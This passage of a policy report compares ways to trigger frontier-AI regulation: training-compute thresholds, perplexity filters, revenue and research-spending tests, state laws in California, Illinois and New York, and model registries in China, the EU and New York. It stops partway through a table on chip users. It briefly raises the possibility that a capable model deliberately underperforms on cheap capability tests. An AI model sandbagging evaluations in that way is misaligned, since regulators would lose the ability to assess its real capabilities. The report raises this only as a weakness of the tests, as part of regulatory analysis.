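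Money may be the best measure, even though the amount of computing it buys depends on hardware. Attackers have budgets, and if computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same model becomes more dangerous in practice. A law could cover any model that can carry out a given attack for less than, say, $100,000 of computing. However, a model could cross that threshold years after its release without anyone changing it. The developer could add safeguards at that point if it ran the model on its own servers, but it could not take back parameters it had already published.

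### Finding the models to test

The usual reply to these problems is to keep compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, and use capability tests to decide which duties apply. The EU's Article 51 works roughly this way for models above the threshold. The filter is needed because no regulator could test every model thoroughly. OpenAI's browser trial took 41 hours of computing with many agents, plus the experts' time.

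If a new training method made operations impossible to count, regulators would need another trigger. They could use a company's size or spending, which the next section discusses. Watson, whose work Ansari summarizes, proposes weighting several factors that drive capability, but companies would have good reason to dispute the weights.

Tests that take little compute are another possible filter. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are not yet at the frontier, begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations that check a model against a general capability threshold. More demanding measures come later. If a model with 200 billion parameters answers 1,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each, it does about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one 30-millionth as many as the training run in the earlier example. Every developer could afford to run such a test on any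 hardware. But the questions would leak, or models would come to answer nearly all of them correctly, and a model capable enough to be a concern might also be able to underperform on purpose.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive and president published on November 30, proposes that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. It would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. The proposal builds on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

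Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. Suppose a model gave the next four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 16, or about 5.7. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity has advantages as a filter because it doesn't depend on the chip or the number of training operations, and it takes little computing to measure. Developers already track closely related figures while they train, so a rule could require a full capability test each time perplexity fell by a set amount, rather than on fixed dates or after a set number of operations.

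Comparing models from different companies is harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges this. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. If the first model divides it into 250 tokens, its perplexity is 2² = 4. If the second divides it into 200, its perplexity is 2²·⁵, or about 5.7. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this discrepancy, since both models would score 0.5 bits per character.

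The figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A regulator could solve that by running every model on a secret collection of text. The text would have to be new, because a model predicts passages from its training data unusually well.

Perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, a more basic weakness that Pachocki also acknowledges. A developer could train a model to reason for longer, making it far more capable without changing its perplexity. A filter based on perplexity would therefore miss some of the same models as one based on training compute. It also wouldn't be useful for models trained on proteins instead of text, so regulators would still need a separate way to find specialized biological models.

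## Can a company's size or spending replace compute as the trigger?

An entity-based trigger places duties on a developer because of its revenue or research spending, and those duties can cover everything it does with AI. Regulators don't have to identify dangerous models, count computing operations or choose a passing score to decide whether the law applies.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this approach. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The wording doesn't mention chips or computing operations. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

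They argue in part that training compute has become a poor proxy. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They also object to capability triggers, because a developer that takes on duties only once somebody finds a dangerous ability in its model has a reason not to look for one.

Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method from a careless company, or a badly vetted employee could sabotage its safety systems. A company could also run dozens of small models together, each below any threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the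 factory, so the law can regulate them product by product.

Regulating the company rather than each model also avoids having to define a "new" model. A developer could report at regular intervals any major new capabilities it has found, whether they came from training a new model or from adding software to an old one.

Three weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had advised against most developer-level thresholds in their report for California's governor. Small organizations can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a threshold based on headcount might miss even OpenAI or Anthropic. It could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying AI out. A threshold based on AI research spending would exclude that company, but it could still miss a small laboratory that doesn't spend much.

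CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* cautions against relying on compute alone, but it points out that compute thresholds have the advantage of automatically exempting small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. However, that exemption depends on the price of chips.

### Money tests in state law

No US state has replaced compute with a monetary threshold. The table compares three enacted laws, one vetoed bill and the Ball and Ramakrishnan proposal.

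| Rule | Money test | Compute test | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue added, for the heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training cost above $100 million | Above 10²⁶ operations at first | Cost added, for all duties |
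| Ball and Ramakrishnan | AI research spending above $1 billion | None | Spending replaces compute |

California's law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and give California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

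Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's thresholds "materially identical" to those in California and New York. The law firm Akerman estimates that they cover perhaps a dozen companies. A startup that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has the same basic duties in Illinois as in California, so Akerman's description of startups as exempt isn't quite right.

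New York's RAISE Act originally combined its compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, but lawmakers later brought it into line with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

SB 1047 also combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required a model to meet both, although Bommasani and colleagues describe the bill as using the monetary cost of training. According to Inside Global Tech, from 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations in the compute threshold but not the dollar amount, which would have risen with inflation. If computing had become cheap, the agency couldn't have brought a $50 million model under the bill by lowering the compute threshold, because the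 model would still have fallen below the cost threshold.

All four state measures therefore depend on counting operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no obligations under them if its machines do no "integer or floating-point operations", or if it can plausibly argue that they don't.

### A chip that costs a tenth as much

Suppose a developer with $600 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At the earlier assumptions of $2.50 per H100-hour, 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the training run costs about $351 million, or about $176 million per 10²⁶ operations. The developer spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, with $800 million going to computing (including this run) and $400 million to salaries and everything else.

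If a new digital chip costs one tenth as much per operation, the same training run costs $35 million. The developer's research spending falls to $480 million, because the computing now costs $80 million and salaries haven't changed.

A startup with no revenue then trains an equally capable model on the new chip, also using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and spends $80 million in all.

| Test | Developer on H100s | Developer on the new chip | Startup on the new chip |
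|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| $500 million revenue, on its own | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Both, as in the three state laws | All duties | All duties | Basic duties only |
| 10²⁶ operations and $100 million cost, as in SB 1047 | Covered | Depends on whose prices count | Depends on whose prices count |
| $1 billion in AI research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

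The SB 1047 result is uncertain because the bill priced training at "the average market prices of cloud compute", as reasonably assessed by the developer. If that means the average across all chips, and most clouds still rent out H100s, the run counts as costing about $351 million. If it means the price of renting the chip the developer used, the run costs $35 million and the model isn't covered. The average across all chips falls as clouds adopt the new chip.

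A spending test is in effect a compute threshold that rises as chips get cheaper. On H100s, $100 million buys about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so any model above the 10²⁶ compute threshold also meets the cost test. On the new chip, $100 million buys 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so a model can use almost six times the threshold amount of compute without meeting the cost test.

Lower chip prices affect the research spending test less, because salaries don't fall with them. The developer may also spend its savings on more computing, as Heim and colleagues expect leading developers to do. But it would have to do 7.5 times as much computing as before to bring its spending back above $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers would have to update a company-level trigger much less often than a model-level one. That is plausible while chip prices fall gradually, but less plausible after a tenfold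 drop.

A cheaper chip doesn't directly change a developer's revenue, which comes from customers. It can change revenue indirectly if competition makes the developer pass on its savings. If the developer cut its prices by a quarter without selling more, its revenue would fall to $450 million and it would no longer have the heavier duties.

With the new chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost only about $18 million, so the compute threshold would also lose the exemption for small developers that CSET describes. The revenue test in the state laws restores this exemption. That makes sense if lawmakers worry about burdening startups, but it doesn't help cover a dangerous model that the operation count misses.

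### What accounts can show

Accountants already check revenue, which requires no knowledge of chips. But "gross revenues" can be interpreted in different ways. If customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps a fifth, the developer could claim its revenue is $480 million.

Research spending is harder to check. Google's accounts combine AI research with work on phones and search, so the company would have to decide how to divide the total. The sample wording covers what a company has "spent", which for chips bought outright could mean either the purchase price or the yearly expense in the company's accounts. If a developer pays $2 billion for chips and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show an expense of $400 million a year. An auditor would also need internal budgets to check what a company "plans to spend".

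Financial accounts can't establish the cost of one training run. They may show what a developer paid Amazon in a year, but not how much of the rented time went into each model. To apply SB 1047's test, an auditor would have needed logs of which chips ran each job and for how long.

Under the three state laws, an auditor who has only a company's accounts can determine that its revenue is too low for the heavier duties to apply. To determine that they do apply, the auditor also needs an operation count, which the company makes itself. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring every company above a certain level of AI spending to submit its operation count or explain why it can't produce one.

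From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered and whether companies can tell before they start training if they will be. A company already knows its previous year's revenue at that point, which counts in favor of a revenue test.

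### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

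The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on its safety framework and public reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read it on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

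Most audit work doesn't depend on which chips a company uses. For example, an auditor can check whether the company carried out the risk assessments it promised. But a company has no duty to hire an auditor until it qualifies as a large frontier developer. If it wrongly concludes that its models are below 10²⁶ operations, it won't hire an auditor, who might have noticed the mistake.

The act also leaves the developer to choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. They also recommend continuous monitoring between full audits, because a finding can be out of date within weeks. Under the Illinois schedule, a developer could release several models between one audit and the next.

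Few firms are ready to do these audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a California bill, apparently an early draft of SB 53, would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has allowed about 18 months from signing.

Another way to supervise companies would be a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI, and discusses a design that would bind all frontier developers. Someone would still have to define "frontier developer", and if the definition used 10²⁶ operations, membership would still depend on compute.

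### Who falls outside

**Well-funded newcomers.** A startup can raise $3 billion and train a leading model before it has any customers, so a test based on the previous year's revenue would cover it late. If it earned nothing in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028, it would have no heavier duties until 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test includes planned spending, so it would cover such a company in its first year without measuring hardware. However, a large fall in chip prices could take the company back below the threshold. A test of money raised from investors would be steadier, but it would also cover companies that raised the money for something else.

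The startup with an $80 million budget is the harder case. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. California's legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation. Lowering the spending threshold to $50 million would cover the startup but also many harmless companies. Dropping the revenue test would extend the heavier duties to the startup, but the rule would then rely entirely on the operation count. A capability test would avoid both problems if regulators knew which models to test.

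**Government laboratories.** Illinois and New York apply their acts only to a nongovernmental "person", so the acts don't cover government laboratories, whatever their budgets. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a research consortium. A national law could include public bodies and use their annual budgets as the trigger, without measuring hardware. But budgets for military research are often secret, and no domestic law can make a foreign government disclose its spending. A treaty could require disclosure, but governments that didn't trust each other's accounts would probably want to inspect the hardware as well.

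**Affiliates.** A developer could split its research among several companies, each below the threshold. Regulators can count related companies together without measuring hardware. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to do this, as banking regulators do when one owner controls several firms. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. The three state laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control, so if one person controls a carmaker and an AI startup with no sales, the carmaker's revenue counts toward the startup's total.

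A common-control rule doesn't cover a large investor that lacks control. Suppose a cloud company gives a startup computing in exchange for a 20% stake. The startup's accounts could show almost no spending on research. A law could value the computing at market prices, but someone would then have to record how many chips the startup used and find a price for them, so the law would again depend on measuring hardware.

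A developer that publishes its model's parameters may earn little from the model while other companies sell access to copies. If the developer has $40 million in revenue and ten cloud companies earn $2 billion from its model, none of the eleven is a large frontier developer on the basis of this model, because the ten didn't train it and the developer earns too little.

One remedy is to count users or downloads, as the EU does when it considers a model's reach. This doesn't depend on hardware, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers of open models may not know how many people use their models, so officials might have to monitor the market themselves. SB 1047 would instead have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. This would have included companies that heavily modify an open model, but it relied on both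 an operation count and a price for computing.

### Joining the tests with "or"

The three state laws impose the heavier duties only on companies with both high revenue and a high operation count, so a company avoids them by staying below either threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a legislature could instead cover companies that meet either one of two tests. A law that applied to any company with revenue above $500 million or 10²⁶ operations would cover large supermarket chains, so the financial test would have to be specific to AI, such as their threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending.

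With that wording, a developer that spent $1.2 billion and trained on analog machines would be covered even if nobody could count its operations. The startup using the cheap digital chip would be covered by its operation count. A startup that trained a dangerous model cheaply on analog machines would meet neither test, so only a capability test could cover it.

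## Can models be registered without measuring hardware?

Officials can't test a model they don't know exists, so model registration requires a company to notify an authority of a model, or file details of it, before or soon after training or release.

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that the public couldn't see clearly enough who was responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI. They wanted to start with a simple registration process that gathered basic information. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, turned this into a detailed design.

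### What a developer would file

Under the 2024 design, a developer registers a model before giving the public access to it, and can then release it without waiting for approval. The government runs the registry and can fine a developer that doesn't comply a percentage of its turnover. Companies that use frontier models have to check for a registration, so a developer that doesn't register also loses customers.

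McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier, as the US does for pesticides, which companies must register before manufacturing. But AI developers build many models they never release, and a filing early in development can't include the final amount of compute or reliable test results. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, and want governments to eventually look into models during development.

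A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations.
- Its developer trained it on at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters for each token.
- Its developer trained it with at least 10²³ floating-point operations, and its training data or demonstrated abilities relate to a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

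The token and parameter conditions don't depend on hardware, because a developer can count both without knowing anything about the chips. But the limits are too high to replace the operation count. By the usual formula, a model just below both limits takes almost 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. So a developer that used analog machines and disputed the operation count could use nearly six times the threshold compute without registering.

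Lower limits would close this gap. If the law set them at 4 × 10¹³ tokens and 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters, any model below both would take fewer than 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the formula. But these limits would also cover some smaller training runs. For example, a model with 500 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes only 3 × 10²⁵ operations but would exceed the new parameter limit.

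Developers would still have to report on hardware when they register a model. The form covers the company, the model's size and architecture, its training data, security and test results, the compute used, and "general information about the hardware". This does little harm if the duty to file doesn't depend on the hardware details. A developer could write that it used 4,000 optical processors for 90 days, state how much electricity they drew, and explain why it can't give an operation count. A registry can therefore collect chip counts and still have a hardware-independent trigger, as long as officials accept forms without an operation count.

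### China: services for the public

Under China's registration system, providers must file a generative AI service if it has "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The system has no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot may have to file, while a much larger model that a company uses only for its own research does not.

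China has two kinds of filing. Under rules on algorithms announced in 2021, a provider must report its name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, according to McKernon and colleagues. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, added a more demanding procedure. The provider must assess the service, apply through its local cyberspace office and complete the filing with the national Cyberspace Administration, in practice before the public launch. A company that only calls a model someone else has filed registers its application locally instead.

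Technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024 suggest what the assessment involves. They call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The provider draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. None of this depends on the chip. But the questions mostly test what the model says, so a model could pass and still be able to break into computer systems.

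By October 31, 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These totals don't show how many models or AI companies China has, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

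The latest filings include three services that run on phones, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun (etnet, *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機*, 2026). A model that runs on a customer's phone doesn't need a data center to answer questions, so rules on sites and cloud customers could fail to cover its use at all. China's filing requirement covers it because the public can use it.

### The EU: notice within two weeks

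Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model meets the 10²⁵ compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold, and can argue for an exception.

Because developers reserve computing power in advance, the notice is usually due early. In the earlier example, the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model would know from its own plan that the training run was going to reach 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its two weeks to give notice would start once it had settled the plan, possibly before training began. If they started only when the model passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, on about day 38 of the 90-day run, the notice would be due on about day 52. If the developer trained the same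 model on analog machines, it could argue that it never learned the model would meet the threshold, because the Act doesn't say how to count the operations.

The technical documentation that developers must keep for the Commission also involves hardware. It includes training compute, training time and energy use. Time and energy would still be meaningful for an analog machine, but they don't determine whether the developer has to notify the Commission.

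If the Commission learns of a model above the threshold that its developer has not notified, it can designate the model anyway. It must also publish a list of models whose developers have the heavier duties. No public figure seems to exist for how many models developers have notified or the Commission has listed. Bertuzzi's estimate of tens of models gives only a rough idea of how many notices to expect. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, but no fine for a missing notice appears to be public.

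The AI Act also provides for a separate register of high-risk systems, such as AI used in education or law enforcement. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. Providers decide whether to register a system based on its purpose, so they don't need to count operations. But a general-purpose model doesn't have to be registered there just because it is powerful.

### New York: a list of developers

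In New York, hardware affects who has to register but not what they file. Only large frontier developers, which meet both the 10²⁶-operation threshold and the revenue test, have to register. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the deadline as January 1, 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the system. The office was still hiring in September, when the governor announced its first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

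The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the developer to file a statement with its business names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, while a listed company names only owners of at least 50%. The section doesn't require information about chips or operations, or even the names of the models, although the office can add questions. The public list will also show developers rather than models.

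Models are disclosed separately from registration. A frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. But officials can't use the registration statement to check whether a report is missing, because the developer doesn't have to list its models there.

Developers renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. They also share the office's costs "pro rata". If the office costs $6 million a year and 12 registered developers pay equal shares, each owes $500,000.

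A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which could matter more than the daily penalty. But a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

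| | China | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Provider of the service | Developer of the model | Large frontier developer |
| Trigger | Public reach or influence | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | 10²⁶ operations and revenue |
| Timing | In practice before public launch | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will be met | By January 1, 2027, then every two years or after changes |
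| Content | Service details and assessment | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Company, owners and contacts |
| Check | Local and national cyberspace offices | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | Office can penalize false statements after a hearing |
| Sanction | Order to correct or suspend the service | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1,000 a day plus unpaid costs |
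| Where hardware enters | Not in the trigger | Trigger and supporting documents | Trigger |

### Finding a model that nobody filed

A registry contains only what companies file, so officials need other ways to find unregistered models. Models on sale are the easiest to find. In China, an application must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses, so anyone can see when the number is missing. McKernon and colleagues would require business customers to do a similar check. A dishonest company could copy another model's number, so customers would have to look up the number in the registry.

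An EU official can learn from a public release that an unlisted model exists, but the release doesn't show whether training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The official may have only the developer's word for that. A trigger based on public reach is independent of hardware and also easier to enforce, because the official can look at users or downloads instead.

Employees may know about a model before its release, whatever machines the company used to train it, and California's SB 53 requires protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. In New York, members of the public can also report suspected safety incidents. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Because this channel is for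 incidents, an employee who knows only that a company has failed to register a model would have to report it some other way.

The independent audits that Illinois requires could find a model that a registered developer left off its records. They are much less likely to find an unknown developer, which wouldn't have hired an auditor. New York's new testing center has a similar limit because it can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Its scientists can therefore examine a known model but can't search a company's computers for others.

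A cloud company's records could reveal a large training run by an unregistered customer. These records depend more on hardware than the other sources do:

- If the developer switches from GPUs to TPUs, officials can use the records as before.
- If it uses analog or optical machines, the records show hours, spending and electricity but may not show how many operations the machines did. An official could see that the run was large but not whether it required registration.
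- If it rents Huawei chips from a Chinese cloud company, a foreign regulator may not get the records at all. A later release in the regulator's own market would still be visible.
- If it splits the run among 40 providers, each sees only a small customer. An employee who worked on the run would still know about all of it.

A developer that owns its machines leaves no cloud records, so to learn about a model before its release, officials would depend on an auditor, if the company has one, or on an employee willing to speak.

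### Models used only inside a company

Companies use some of the most capable models internally for weeks before selling access to anyone else. McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that requires filing before public release. Under that rule, OpenAI could have filed for Astra almost a month after realizing the model might be at OpenAI's Critical level. China's trigger, which is based on public reach, wouldn't cover internal use.

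Developers can be required to notify the EU before training ends. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the market, so a company that uses a model only internally could argue that it doesn't have to give notice until it plans a release.

New York's law goes further because it also covers developing and operating a frontier model. Large frontier developers must give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under current guidance, these are due within 30 days after the end of each quarter. If a company starts using a model internally on January 2, the state may first hear of it in a summary due on April 30, almost four months later. The summary covers the company's risk assessments, so it may not list all of its models.

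A law could instead require large AI developers to register a model before employees outside the team that built it start using it. Company access records would show when that use began, whatever chips the model ran on. The law would have to cover automated use too, because a model that writes code for other models may have very few human users. Officials would have to get the access records from the developer, perhaps through an auditor, and would have no public release to compare them with.

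### Models anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can run and modify copies without the developer's help. McKernon and colleagues note that access then can't be denied at any single point if the model turns out to be dangerous. Registration before release is therefore especially useful for such models, because officials can ask questions while only the developer has the parameters.

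If the developer is abroad and doesn't file, a country can put the duty on companies that offer the model to its public, as China does. But this doesn't cover someone who downloads the model and runs it privately. The EU keeps the main duty on the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model legally becomes its developer if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 8 × 10²⁴. The company therefore has to count operations even though someone else did most of the training.

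A registry could help identify copies by storing a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from the file that contains its parameters. If an official downloads a file and calculates the same code from it, the file is the registered model. However, changing even one parameter changes the code. A user who converts the parameters from 16 bits to 4 bits to suit a new chip produces a file whose code won't match. The official would then have to compare how the two models answer questions, which takes longer and is less certain.

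### Paperwork and censorship

Developers can object that registration takes engineers away from their work and slows releases. McKernon and colleagues try to limit this by asking mainly for information developers already have. Similar models can share a "family" entry, and a new version needs a complete filing only if it exceeds the best earlier one by a set amount, such as 20% in size, training data or compute. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues consider the quarterly reports the US export agency proposed in 2024 too frequent.

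Registration can be a heavy burden, as in China. Officials in Beijing have reduced the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), but even that is long for a developer that releases a new model every four months. Most of the delay probably comes from assessment and review rather than from registration itself. In New York, by contrast, a developer files its company details and doesn't wait for officials to test the model.

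Another objection is that a leak from the registry could reveal trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would keep sensitive entries confidential. A government could also ask for less information, but filings would then be harder to check. If a developer reports how many machines it used and how much electricity they drew, officials can compare those figures with cloud bills and meter readings. Both figures apply to any chip and reveal less than a description of the model's architecture would.

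The censorship objection is more serious, because China's trigger concerns influence on public opinion. ABC Color reports that the rules also require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid banned content. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and operated.

Supporters of registration can answer that a government censors by setting conditions on content and withholding approval, and that a registry needs neither power. McKernon and colleagues exclude licenses and mandatory standards from their design for now, and they deny that the design is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also list licensing, access restrictions and mandatory off switches among the rules a registry could later support, which gives critics who don't trust future governments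 some reason to worry.

A legislature can reduce the risk by requiring registration when a service reaches, say, a million users, regardless of whether the service influences opinion. It could also bar officials from refusing a registration because of the model's output. But a user threshold would miss a dangerous model with few users, so the law would also need a spending or capability test for developers that don't serve the public.

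## How much depends on a few operators holding most of the compute?

Rules on data centers, cloud customers and models are easier to enforce while a few operators hold most of the world's AI compute. Inspectors have fewer buildings to visit, governments have fewer cloud companies to supervise, and officials can look for unregistered models among a dozen known developers far more easily than among ten thousand. A rule written to apply to any chip can therefore still fail if too many people own the hardware.

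### Makers and owners

The concentration of chip making is separate from the concentration of chip ownership. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing. According to its *AI Chip Components*, TSMC also controls nearly all the advanced packaging capacity that AI chips need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory.

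Chip ownership can be concentrated when chip manufacturing is not, and the reverse. Ten companies could own all the world's accelerators while buying them from fifty factories, and one factory could supply a million small buyers, as happens with phone chips. Export controls rely mainly on there being few makers, because officials then have to reach only those few. Inspections, customer screening and registration rely mainly on there being few owners and users.

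In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the time of GPT-4, Heim called the cloud a second choke point after chip manufacturing, because large cloud companies held most of the chips. He thought that fewer than 100 organizations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time.

### Who owns the chips

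*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when that system started running. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines in the United States had about 75% of the performance, and those in China about 15%.

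The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity in such systems. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so Pilz and colleagues don't compare individual companies. The shift toward companies is probably real, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do, and adding the missing systems would tend to raise the companies' share. But the dataset is too incomplete to determine how many companies own most of the compute.

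Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI counts Meta as a hyperscaler, but Meta has no cloud business whose customers a government could screen. Google alone held about 25%, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%. The remaining quarter or so belonged to xAI, smaller clouds and a large group of other owners that Epoch AI can't break down.

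The two Chinese figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall from 15% to 5%. Pilz and colleagues counted machines located in China, whereas Epoch counts chips sold to Chinese companies and leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity.

Even these statistics depend on hardware. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and convert each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak rate at 8 bits, or at 16 bits if it has no 8-bit mode. Optical processors would not count toward a company's compute until Epoch added them and found a way to rate them.

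Use is concentrated too, but the leading developers use less of the total than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
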